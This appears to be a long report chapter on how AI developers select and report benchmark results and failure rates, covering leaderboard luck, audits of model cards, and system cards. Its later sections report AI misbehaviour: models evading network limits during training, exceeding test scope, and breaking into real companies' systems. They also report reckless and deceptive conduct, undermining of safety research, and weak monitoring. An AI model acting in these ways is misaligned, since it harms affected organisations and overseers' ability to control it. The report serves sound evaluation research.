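OpenAI's explanation is plausible. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page calls such omissions fairly common. Anthropic had used 489 tasks for an earlier model, and Epoch AI uses 484. OpenAI also listed the missing tasks, so outsiders can work out the worst case. An independent test by Vals AI ranked GPT-5 first, so the omission probably didn't create its lead over most rivals. But the omission does show that a gap of 0.4 points was meaningless.

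The same launch page contains subtler choices. OpenAI gave GPT-5 an extra prompt telling it to check its solutions thoroughly, and said that this prompt didn't help its older model o3. For one test of instruction following, OpenAI replaced the usual grader, GPT-4o, because GPT-4o often made mistakes. The introduction highlights a score of 96.7% on the telecom part of τ2-bench, the successor to τ-bench. A table further down shows 62.6% on the airline part, slightly below o3's 64.8%. OpenAI published both scores, but few readers who saw only the first would have guessed that GPT-5 failed more than a third of the airline tasks.

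Such adjustments are common at other launches. For Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic raised the limit on τ-bench from 30 steps to 100, explaining that the model takes more steps when it thinks more. Only one attempt went beyond 50 steps, so the higher limit can't have mattered much. Reiter (2025) describes a larger effect for OpenAI's o1, whose score on SWE-bench Verified was much lower when an outsider reran the test. Reiter thinks OpenAI's changes to the setup could perhaps be justified but made comparisons with other systems meaningless.

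### Records that are partly luck

The top score on a leaderboard is inflated even if every developer enters a single model and publishes everything, because the top model is more likely than the others to have been lucky. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated this effect on 14 benchmarks, several of them for agents.

To estimate how much luck has inflated the top score on SWE-bench Verified, the researchers drew 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and ranked all 173 entries on that sample. They recorded how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full test, and repeated this 5,000 times. They then multiplied the average excess by $\sqrt{268/500}$, because the full test is less noisy than the samples.

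| Benchmark | Tasks | Top score | Adjusted | Entries in the top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 of 173 |
| τ2-bench airline | 50 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 of 7 |
| τ2-bench telecom | 114 | 98.3% | 98.1% | 1 of 7 |
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 of 81 |
| WildBench | 988 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 of 63 |

The test can't reliably separate entries in the same tier. To check the method, Xu and colleagues picked a winner on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored it on the other half. The winner's score on the first half was off by 2.4 points on average, and the adjustment cut this error to 0.7 points.

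During 2025 the record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, and seven of those gains were smaller than the 0.9 points by which luck is estimated to inflate a record. The comparison is rough, because luck had inflated the earlier records too. Even so, beating the record by half a point is weak evidence that a model is better than the previous record holder. Halving the inflation would take about four times as many tasks.

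Yang and Chen ask how many hidden variants a developer could have tested before luck became a reasonable explanation for its published lead. They examined 394 leads between neighbouring models from different providers on the Open LLM Leaderboard, and 391 were too small to be statistically significant even if nobody had tested any hidden variants. The top model's lead was significant. If its hidden variants had correlations between 0.42 and 0.56, the lead would remain significant with 13 to 17 of them, but not with 27, the number Meta tested on Arena. With 27, the lead would be significant only if the correlation were at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for errors in the other estimates. Only the developer knows how many variants there were and how similar they were.

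Selection differs from contamination, which occurs when test items or their answers leak into a model's training data. A secret test set prevents contamination but not selection, because the best of ten scores owes as much to luck on a secret test as on a public one. Audits of agent leaderboards often look for contamination and other leaks. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, checked nine setups on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and confirmed that test material had leaked into the prompts or surrounding software in four. They could not rule out a leak of any kind in any of the nine, but they warn that an open route to the answers doesn't prove that a score is inflated.

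### What selection removes

Developers discard failed runs first, although these are the most informative results for a customer. With the RoBERTa-large recipe described earlier, a customer who trained one model would have a 20% chance of failure. A developer who trained three and published the best would report a failure less than 1% of the time.

Leaving out benchmarks has a similar effect. Suppose a model scores 90% on nine benchmarks and 40% on a tenth. Without the tenth, its mean rises from 85% to 90%, but its lowest score rises from 40% to 90%. Selective reporting therefore hides more about the model's worst cases than about its average performance. It can also distort comparisons. If two companies' models each win on five of ten benchmarks, each company can publish a chart showing only its five wins.

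*GardenBench* (2026) says that developers publish the benchmarks on which their models perform well and leave weaker results undisclosed. How much this inflates published results is unknown. *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tried to estimate it by applying a standard method from economics, designed for data that are not missing at random, to results that papers reported on popular datasets. Eight of the 13 estimates failed, and the other five gave conflicting directions for the bias. The method needs data on a factor, such as a page limit, that affects whether a result is published but not the result itself, and nobody has yet assembled such data.

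### The case for letting developers choose

Hundreds of benchmarks exist, too many for any launch page to cover, and some should be dropped. In February 2026, OpenAI explained why it had stopped using SWE-bench Verified. Its engineers had examined 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, such as tests that rejected correct solutions. That is a good reason to drop a benchmark, but an audit of tasks a model struggled with will mainly find failures that weren't the model's fault. The audit would have missed tasks that the model passed with a bad solution.

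Some evidence also suggests that selective reporting is milder than critics suspect. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated models' abilities once using benchmarks that developers had supposedly optimised for and once using other benchmarks. The two sets of estimates did not differ much more than a random split would produce. With only 9 benchmarks in one set and 10 in the other, the study could have missed a modest effect. Some launch tables also include results that are unfavourable to the developer. In August 2026, a blogger at Onyx Digital Intelligence expected cherry-picking in xAI's table for Grok 4.6, but found that rivals had the best score on seven of the ten benchmarks (*The table was honest*).

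Independent testing is the best argument for letting developers choose which scores to publish, but it mostly corrects the published scores and helps much less with the ones developers leave out. Epoch AI and Vals AI test released models themselves, with settings the developer doesn't control, so a company gains less from a flattering prompt or a favourable number of attempts. In the public records examined by *Evaluation Cards* (2026), the developer was the only source for 15.1% of agent benchmark results and 0.8% of safety benchmark results. But two sources rarely reported scores for the same model on the same benchmark, and when they did, the scores often differed. Independent testers also can't test a variant the developer never released, or see an internal benchmark on which the model did badly.

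### Remedies

The simplest remedy is for developers to state how many variants, prompts and settings they tried. Readers could then use the table above to judge how much of a gain might be luck. Singh and colleagues want Arena to go further by publishing every private score permanently and capping the number of variants, for example at three per provider at a time. Yang and Chen want leaderboards to ask developers for the number of candidates and a record showing that they fixed the list before seeing any results. They point out that the number alone proves little, since outsiders can't check it. The most reliable way to correct for luck is to choose the variant on one set of cases and report its score on another.

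Preregistration means publishing a dated plan, before testing, of what a developer will measure and report. The plan would name the benchmarks, the number of attempts, the settings and the rival models. Preregistration is almost unknown in AI. *Evaluation Cards* includes a field for a link to such a plan, but the field was empty in every public record. Even the temperature setting was missing from 93.9% of results, which makes it hard to tell whether two scores are comparable. For tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) urges developers to state in advance which results would indicate a substantial rise in risk. Otherwise a company can see a worrying score and then decide that it is acceptable.

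A developer could still run the tests privately and register the plan afterwards, so preregistration works best when someone else controls access to the test. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) list unlimited reruns by developers among 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users, and suggest that benchmark owners restrict on-demand testing.

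A fixed reporting set needs less policing. The developer reports the same benchmarks with the same settings at every release, and readers notice if one disappears. Benchmarks become less useful over time, so the developer needs a way to retire them, such as reporting the old and new benchmarks side by side for one release and explaining the change. OpenAI's list of 23 omitted tasks is a good example of how to disclose smaller omissions.

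A plan for which numbers to publish, or a fixed set of numbers, will not reveal the worst failures if it includes only mean scores. It also has to commit the developer to publishing the results for each group, the number of failed training runs and the number of severe errors, however bad they are.

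## What audits of papers and model cards have found

Researchers have audited hundreds of papers and thousands of model cards to see how often developers publish more than a mean. Reviewers typically take a sample and record whether each document contains a certain item, such as an error bar. Samples and definitions differ a lot between audits, so their percentages are rarely comparable.

### Papers without error bars

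Király, Mateen and Sonabend (2018) reviewed 121 papers from the 2017 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, that proposed a way of learning from labelled tables of data. Two of the three reviewers coded each paper, and the third resolved disagreements. Confidence intervals appeared in 32% of the papers, but none explained how the researchers had calculated them. Only 3% formally compared the new method with its rivals, for example with a significance test.

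Hutchinson and colleagues read 200 papers from ACL (language, 2017 to 2021), CVPR (vision, 2019 to 2021) and MICCAI (medical imaging, 2021). Of the 195 papers with evaluations, 26 gave error bars or otherwise reported variation across runs, and 31 tested for statistical significance.

| Papers | Number | Error bars or intervals | Significance tests or similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2017, tabular data | 121 | 32% | 3% |
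| ACL 2017–2021 | 97 | 10% | 25% |
| CVPR 2019–2021 | 73 | 8% | 0% |
| MICCAI 2021 | 25 | 40% | 28% |

Practice varies by field, so the table doesn't show that reporting got worse after 2017. The MICCAI figure is also imprecise because it comes from only 25 papers. The true share of papers with error bars could be anywhere from about 23% to 59%.

Statistical reporting is no better in papers on language models. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, started from 46,114 papers that six leading conferences published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search and a language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The nearest equivalent figure in the older audit is between 21% and 29%, depending on how many papers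 had both error bars and significance tests. The comparison is imperfect because papers that introduce benchmarks have a different purpose from papers that introduce methods.

Bean and colleagues had a second reviewer code 46 of the papers. Agreement between reviewers averaged 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so small differences between their percentages mean little.

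They also found that 40.7% of the papers scored answers only by exact matching, which gives every wrong answer a zero, however serious the mistake. Only 17.1% of the papers chose any of their test cases at random from a defined set of possible tasks. The upper confidence bounds used for rare failures assume a random sample, so for most of these benchmarks a tester could calculate a bound but would struggle to say what it applied to.

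Hutchinson and colleagues also found that the papers rarely broke results down by group and never included fairness analyses, although all dated from 2017 or later, when researchers were well aware of the issue. The papers typically gave no concrete examples of a model's behaviour and no analysis of its errors. This second finding bears more directly on hidden failures than a count of error bars does, but it rests on an impression from reading the papers rather than a tally.

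### More code and data, but few full results

Researchers have become much more open in other respects. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to read 56,800 papers published by five leading conferences from 2014 to 2024. They checked its accuracy against hand-labeled papers. Among the 52,328 papers with experiments, the share that provided code and used public data rose from 11% to 64%.

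This is progress because an outsider with the code and data can, in principle, rerun the experiment and examine the groups, cases and seeds that the paper left out. It is less certain how often that works. Coakley and colleagues estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%, but they rely on an earlier study that reproduced six of seven papers with both code and data, and five of 15 with data alone. Six of seven is compatible with a true rate from 49% to 97%.

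If researchers published the result for every case, outsiders wouldn't need to rerun anything. Burnell and colleagues want researchers to do this, and they cite Gundersen and Kjensmo, who found that only 4% of the papers they audited released their results in full. Gundersen and Kjensmo coded 400 papers by hand for 20 items each, drawing them from two general AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, between 2013 and 2016.

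The 4% figure is therefore about a decade old, and the new audit doesn't update it. Coakley and colleagues began with the same 400 papers and 20 items, but dropped the item on results because it gave them too few examples to check whether the language model could label it reliably. Their final seven items were pseudocode, code, datasets, data splits, hardware, software and the experimental setup. A paper could provide all seven and still report only a mean from one training run.

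### What the NeurIPS checklist asks

NeurIPS introduced its current paper checklist in 2021, drawing on an earlier reproducibility checklist and on model cards. The checklist was still mandatory in 2026, and the organisers reject papers without it before review.

Question 7 is whether the paper reports error bars "suitably and correctly defined" or other appropriate information about statistical significance. Under the NeurIPS guidelines, authors should answer "yes" if they give error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests at least for the experiments behind their main claims. They should state what variation the bars capture, such as the data split or the model's random starting values. They should also explain how they calculated the bars and say whether they show the standard deviation of the results or the standard error of the mean.

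Authors may also answer "no" and give a reason, and a "no" is generally not grounds for rejection. The guidelines give the amount of computing required as an example of a good reason. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives this reason for reporting single runs, and instead tests whether the same trends appear across model sizes and training setups. This is a reasonable check that a method works in general, but it can't show how often training fails in any one setup.

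Nobody knows whether the question has made error bars more common. Coakley and colleagues tested whether their seven items, which don't include error bars, spread faster after conferences adopted checklists or similar guidelines. Only 15 of the 35 trends (seven items at five conferences) were steeper afterwards, which is no better than chance. The test is somewhat strict, since an item that most papers already include can't keep spreading at the same rate.

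Hardware was the one exception. The share of NeurIPS papers that described their hardware rose by 0.8 percentage points a year before the first checklist and by 11.7 points a year afterwards. Describing hardware takes a sentence or two, so checklists may work best for information that is very easy to provide.

Even if every author answered "yes" to Question 7, the worst failures could stay hidden. For a system with accuracy $a$ on $n$ independent cases, the usual standard error is

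$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

The error bar depends only on the accuracy and the number of cases, so a reader who knows both can calculate it. The hypothetical systems A and B, both 95% accurate on 10,000 cases, therefore have the same error bar of about ±0.4 points, even though B fails most people in one group and makes ten disastrous errors.

Error bars over several training runs add information, but mostly about the mean. For the RoBERTa-large recipe that failed in 12 of 59 runs, a 95% interval for the mean score would be roughly 0.84 to 0.93, but almost none of the runs scored in that range.

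The checklist also has a question on limitations, which advises authors to consider what makes their method perform badly, such as poor light for face recognition. Another question, on computing resources, asks whether the project used more computing than the published experiments, for instance on failed experiments left out of the paper. Readers might learn from the answer that some experiments failed, but not which ones or how. No question asks for the lowest score of any group, the worst training run or the most serious error.

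### Model cards

Model cards were meant to cover some of this, since their standard sections include evaluation and limitations. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) studied the cards on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. In October 2022 the site hosted 74,970 models, of which 32,111 had a card. Using keyword searches, the researchers found that the training section was filled in on 74.3% of cards, the limitations section on 17.4% and the evaluation section on 15.4%.

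The cards of the 100 most downloaded models were better, with an evaluation section in 47% and a limitations section in 39%. But an automated topic analysis found performance figures in only 26.9% of the evaluation sections. Liang and colleagues add that these figures tend to cover the whole test set, not particular groups.

Later audits found test results far more often. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that over 90% of 100 Hugging Face cards included evaluation metrics. The difference is partly due to method, because a search for an evaluation section can miss a score elsewhere on the card. The later sample was also far smaller.

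Choi and colleagues, who propose adding a recipe card to model cards, sampled 300 of the 5,000 most downloaded fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face in October 2026. They read the cards of the top 100 and of 200 others picked at random. Four of the 300 models had no card.

| The card | Random sample (198 cards) | Most downloaded (98 cards) |
|---|---|---|
| Lists training settings | 129 | 33 |
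| Lists a fixed seed | 110 | 22 |
| Gives evaluation numbers | 144 | 48 |
| Gives results from more than one training run | 3 | 0 |
| Mentions variation between seeds | 5 | 0 |
| Discloses that the developer chose among seeds | 1 | 1 |
| Gives the share of runs that failed | 0 | 0 |

None of the 198 randomly sampled cards gave a failure rate. By the rule of three, this means with 95% confidence that at most about 1.5% of the cards in the pool give one. This is strong evidence that cards for popular fine-tuned models almost never report failure rates. It is weaker evidence about the largest models, whose developers usually publish longer reports.

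Software generates much of what the cards contain. Half of the random sample used a template that Hugging Face's training program fills in automatically with the settings, seed and score of one run. The default seed is 42, and of the cards in that sample that listed a seed, 84% listed 42. A listed seed is therefore poor evidence that a developer thought about how much the result depends on it. The template also makes a single score the easiest thing to publish. The same software could presumably collect the scores of several runs, if a developer did them.

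Liang and colleagues tested whether better cards attract users. One of them wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models with little or no documentation, and weekly downloads rose moderately compared with those of similar models. Each card took about 40 minutes to write, which is longer than the missing training runs take for a model as small as BERT-base.

### Scores across the public record

The widest audit, *Evaluation Cards*, also proposes a reporting format. The audit's dataset combines leaderboards, the output of common testing software and contributions from volunteers, and holds about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. In June 2026, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the maximum answer length. No result on an agent benchmark included a description of the test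 plan or of the limits on the agent.

Developers documented their tests less thoroughly than outsiders did. Across the 180 model-benchmark pairs for which the dataset had results from both, outsiders reported an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, while developers reported none.

Evaluation settings that papers leave out can affect scores more than the differences between models do. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) give the example of LLaMA-65B, an older language model that scored 63.7 on MMLU with one evaluation program and 48.8 with another. The programs worded the prompts and extracted the answers differently. In *Are We Learning Yet?*, Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021) reviewed 107 critical surveys from many areas of machine learning and found the same faults recurring. In machine translation, for example, choices that papers often left unstated could change a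 model's score by as much as 1.8 points, while 0.14 points separated first and second place on one leaderboard.

Benchmarks themselves came with little explanation. *Evaluation Cards* checks for 28 items, including a benchmark's goals, intended uses and known limitations. The score was always present, but the median benchmark had only about three of the 28 items (10.7%).

Of the pairs of a model and a benchmark, 98.2% had a score from only one party. Where several parties had reported scores, the scores differed by more than 5% for 7.2% of pairs. The rate was 51.9% among the 181 groups of results where more than one organisation had reported on the same metric, but those groups are a tiny part of the dataset. Neither rate accounts for chance, and on a benchmark of 30 questions, two extra correct answers are enough to exceed the 5% threshold.

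The dataset may also miss settings that developers did disclose, such as a temperature stated in an appendix but left off the leaderboard from which the dataset took the score. The 96.5% therefore describes what readers find in public databases better than it describes what developers have disclosed. The dataset also over-represents English-language benchmarks and the most advanced models. The basic settings don't include the seed, so the 96.5% would have been no lower if every developer had published it.

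### Looking for the failures themselves

Most of these audits count missing statistics or documentation. Masters and colleagues studied failures more directly, but in software instead of papers. They read the code of 50 popular repositories for training and testing AI systems, mainly agents, to see what happens when an attempt breaks down, for example because the model returns nothing, the test environment crashes or the grader can't read the answer. None of the 50 reported the number of failed or skipped attempts next to the main score.

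The researchers scored 51 entries because one repository handled failures in two ways. In 31 entries, the software dropped failures without showing a count. In 11, it counted them in the score, and in nine it recorded them somewhere else. This choice can change the result. Suppose an agent solves 70 of 100 tasks, gets 20 wrong and crashes on 10. Its score is 70% if the crashes count as wrong answers and 78% if the software drops them. A reader cannot tell from either score that the agent crashed on 10 tasks.

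The repositories were popular, not a random sample, and Masters and colleagues are promoting their own reporting format. Still, neither fact easily explains a result of zero out of 50. The larger limitation is that the audit counts only technical breakdowns as failed attempts. An agent that deletes a customer's files and then finishes normally would not count, so the audit doesn't show how often researchers report severe harm.

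A second part of the same study gives a better idea of what unpublished analysis might contain. Masters and colleagues used records released by four research teams to calculate results that the original publications had not reported. Of the responses certified as safe in GAP, a study of whether agents use tools safely, 20.6% made a forbidden tool call. Four sets of records can't show how common such discrepancies are, but this one could be found only because the team had released more than its scores.

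Researchers may have done an analysis without publishing it. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) answers "no" to the checklist's question on error bars, yet its researchers trained with three seeds and published the averages and the best results, so they must have seen the worst results too. Two of the model cards in Choi and colleagues' survey disclose that the released model was the best of three seeds, and a third card mentions that a run with a different learning rate collapsed to guessing and was discarded. Audits therefore measure what developers publish, and probably understate what they know. In cases like these, publishing the missing numbers would have required no extra training.

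## What model cards and system cards say about failures

Few of the cards in those audits resemble the original proposal. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that developers publish a short document with each model, chiefly to show how well it works for different groups of people. One precedent came from medicine, where women received overdoses of some drugs that researchers had tested only on men. The FDA now requires drug companies to report clinical trial results by age, race and gender.

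Mitchell and colleagues also wanted results for combinations of groups, and cited a case that Emma DeGraffenreid and other Black women lost against General Motors in 1976. The court rejected their discrimination claim because the company hired plenty of women and Black people. But the women were white and worked in offices, while the Black employees were men and worked in the factory. Separate figures for women and for Black people would have looked fine, just as separate error rates by sex and by skin type understated the problem in *Gender Shades*.

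*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) summarises the proposed card's nine sections. The quantitative analyses section is meant to give results for every relevant factor and for combinations of factors. The proposal came with two sample cards, one for a smile detector and one for a toxic comment detector. On the smile detector's card, the "smiling" label was wrong more often for older men than for other groups.

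### From model cards to system cards

A language model that writes software, answers medical questions and runs commands on a computer can fail in far more ways than a smile detector, which can only miss a smile or report one that isn't there. The language model's behaviour also depends on the filters and monitoring around it. OpenAI published a "system card" with GPT-4 in 2023. Anthropic called its 2024 report on Claude 3 a model card, but later adopted OpenAI's term. The word "system" fits Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 because the two products are the same model with different safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

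System cards are much longer than model cards and divide up failures differently. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the system card for Fable 5.2 section by section. The review's headings include biological threats, sandbox escapes (breaking out of a closed-off computing environment), honesty and behaviour during pilot use. None of the headings is for a group of users. OpenAI does single out one group in its summary of safety tests for GPT-6 Astra, reporting that the model applies age-appropriate limits more consistently for users under 18. Dividing failures by type of behaviour makes sense for agents, but a reader who wants to know whether a model gives worse medical advice in Swahili also needs results broken down by user group.

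### Rates and their denominators

System cards and their accompanying reports contain some failure rates. The notes *Reward Hacking* summarise what Anthropic found when it reviewed several hundred thousand training transcripts of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model. In about 0.05% of training episodes, the model tried to get round the limits on its network access to download data and take a shortcut. It succeeded in about 0.01% of episodes. At these rates, a test of 1,000 episodes would have a 61% chance of containing no attempts and a 90% chance of containing no successful ones.

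Outside testing produced a much higher figure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a trial in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs (95% interval about 10% to 36%), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, which it no longer does, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off, so the rate can't be applied to ordinary customers' use.

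The number of transcripts searched matters most in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). During tests built by one outside partner, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the tests connected to the open internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

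| Behaviour | Failures found | Transcripts or runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview tries to get round network limits in training | – | several hundred thousand | 1 in 2,000 |
| Mythos Preview succeeds | – | several hundred thousand | 1 in 10,000 |
| Mythos 5 takes unsanctioned actions in the UK test | 9 | 43 | 1 in 5 |
| Claude models enter real systems, first search | 3 | 141,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
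| Claude models enter real systems, widest search | 4 | 481 million | 1 in 120 million |

The last two rows describe almost the same events, but their rates differ by a factor of about 2,600. The wide search was a good way to look for further incidents, but its total is a poor denominator because it included many transcripts in which the model was doing something unrelated and had no opportunity to break into anything. The first search gives a more useful rate because it covered cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. The most useful rate would include only tests that were actually connected to the internet.

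Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the totals, because readers can see the problem from them. Announcing only "four incidents in 481 million transcripts" would have been accurate but very misleading.

### How the developers compare

Counts of what a model can do are easier to find than counts of how its work goes wrong. The Fable 5.2 card describes an exercise in which teams of scientists used the model to work on hard research problems. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, 13 of 16 participants in one scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. With so few people, the 95% interval runs from 54% to 96%. Anthropic describes the model's faults in words, as "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing research of only shallow relevance and overrating the novelty of small changes to existing work. Scientists learn more from this description than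 from a score, because they know what to check, but they don't learn how often to expect these failures.

Mowshowitz's main complaint about the biology results is that Anthropic doesn't make clear what higher score would have changed its decision. Many other safety scores have the same problem. Readers can see that a score went up, but not how close it came to the level at which the company would have held the model back.

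OpenAI reports many of its results as comparisons. According to the summary for GPT-6 Astra, the model responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to "challenging requests drawn from production", meaning difficult requests from real users, and also refuses fewer harmless ones. Testing on real requests is a strength, but a comparison with the previous model doesn't show how often either one fails. A failure rate on challenging requests is also hard to convert into a rate for all users without knowing how common those requests are. A model that fails on 2% of them would produce two such failures per million requests overall if one request in 10,000 is challenging, and 200 per million if one in 100 is.

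OpenAI is unusually direct about the limits of its tests. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it wrote in the card's change log that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". In the same update, it clarified which tests it had built after training the model, which matters because a model may do well on a test that resembles its training and badly elsewhere. Anthropic also keeps a change log. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, it corrected its description of one set of results, among other things. Public corrections are good practice, although most people who read a system card probably do so on launch day, before such corrections appear.

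*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and others from OpenAI and Google. Simula's researchers judged that Anthropic gave more information than its rivals about contamination and about how its models compare with competitors', although it had stopped disclosing some details about contamination. They found similar limits on transparency and reproducibility at all three companies. For example, outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest results because these depend on internal software, very large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use.

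Simula's sharpest criticism is that Anthropic reported declines in Mythos 5's safety beneath what the researchers call a reassuring headline. The UK's AI Security Institute had found the model about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research, that is, to work against attempts to test it. Its safeguards had also become worse at blocking prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads, and it handled self-harm risks less well. The researchers found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

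The criticism seems fair, though Simula's summary gives only the ratio, "seven times", and not the underlying rates. A rise from 0.1% to 0.7% and a rise from 10% to 70% are both sevenfold, but they call for very different responses.

Readers can learn little about severity from these companies' figures unless someone has graded the failures. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, used a promising format in a June 2026 progress report (METR, 2026). It placed incidents on a chart with two axes, one for how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended and the other for how deceptive it was. An agent that openly exceeds its permissions appears in a different corner from one that stays within them but lies about its results. Readers can open each incident to see the details and check METR's placement.

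### Looking for misbehaviour in real use

Some failures appear only in long stretches of ordinary work, and the developer's own staff are often the first to see them. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview has sections on reports from pilot use and on "offline monitoring", in which software reads transcripts after the work is done. The company had also introduced a 24-hour review before using the model as an agent internally. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, by the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the most concerning behaviour emerged only after this review, when staff were using the model under monitoring.

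Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions. Anthropic described the final model as greatly improved but said that reckless and deceptive behaviour did not seem to have vanished entirely. The early incidents are still useful to outsiders because they show what kind of failure this way of training can produce, and because a fix that works in most situations may leave the failure in place in a few.

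Once a model has millions of users, people can read only a tiny share of what it does. A developer can instead take a sample of conversations, have a language model flag the suspicious ones, and ask people to check those. Suppose the sample contains a million conversations, the language model flags 500, and people confirm that 100 are real failures. That gives a rate of one failure in 10,000 conversations, but it counts only failures the language model flagged. If people also read 2,000 of the unflagged conversations and find no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.15% on the failure rate among the rest. Up to about 1,500 failures could still be hidden there, 15 times as many as the developer found. To lower that bound to 100, people would have to read about 30,000 unflagged conversations and find no failures.

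Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts worked similarly. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test of its accuracy. A search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of catching all four. Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the search, so they were probably easier to find than unfamiliar ones would be. And because the search begins with signs of internet access, it can't find misbehaviour that took place entirely offline.

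Developers can make estimates before release by replaying old conversations with a new model, as OpenAI does. A language model does the grading, which is a weakness of all these methods. Replaying an agent's work is also harder than replaying a chat, which needs only a new answer, because the developer must convincingly copy the files, websites and other people that the agent would have dealt with.

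Anthropic acknowledges that the most worrying behaviour is still difficult to find before release. Besides fixing the training tasks that reward misbehaviour, it plans to publish regular updates on what it learns about its models after their system cards come out. Such updates are probably the right response, because a system card appears on the day a model is released, when the developer has seen almost none of the use in which a one-in-a-million failure would show up.

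### What outside reviewers learned from withheld passages

Developers leave some of what they know out of the public versions of their reports. The most detailed example is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which covers several models and argues from numbered claims. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and the report claims that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting the model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". It also claims that other means are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from such misalignment. Stating probabilities in words makes the argument easy to follow but hard to check. If "somewhat likely" means 60%, the remaining risk is twice as large as if it means 80%.

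Anthropic lists several ways the argument could fail, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. OpenAI has the same difficulty, and in its change log for GPT-6 Astra it tells readers to interpret clean results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness, meaning signs that the model recognises it is being tested.

METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), read the unredacted version of Anthropic's argument about misalignment. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* agreed, as a best guess, that the models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe. They thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that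 its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring, an important safeguard, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public report would therefore have had too favourable a view of the monitoring, even if every sentence in the report was true. The weakness also affects how to interpret Anthropic's incident counts, since weaker monitoring finds fewer incidents.

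Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from the internal report, without access to the underlying data. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments. Still, an outsider who reads a favourable review written on these terms can't tell whether an unfavourable one would have been published.

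METR had better terms for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic shared extensive private data. It could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

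METR had used similar statements before. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6 with access to five passages missing from the public version. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. It states that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. This disclosure takes little effort and is useful because it tells readers whether the information they can't see would have mattered.

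### Good and bad reasons for leaving things out

Developers have sound reasons for withholding some material. A full transcript of a model breaking into a company's network could teach someone else how to do it. Transcripts of real use contain people's private conversations. Publishing a test's text can contaminate the training data of later models.

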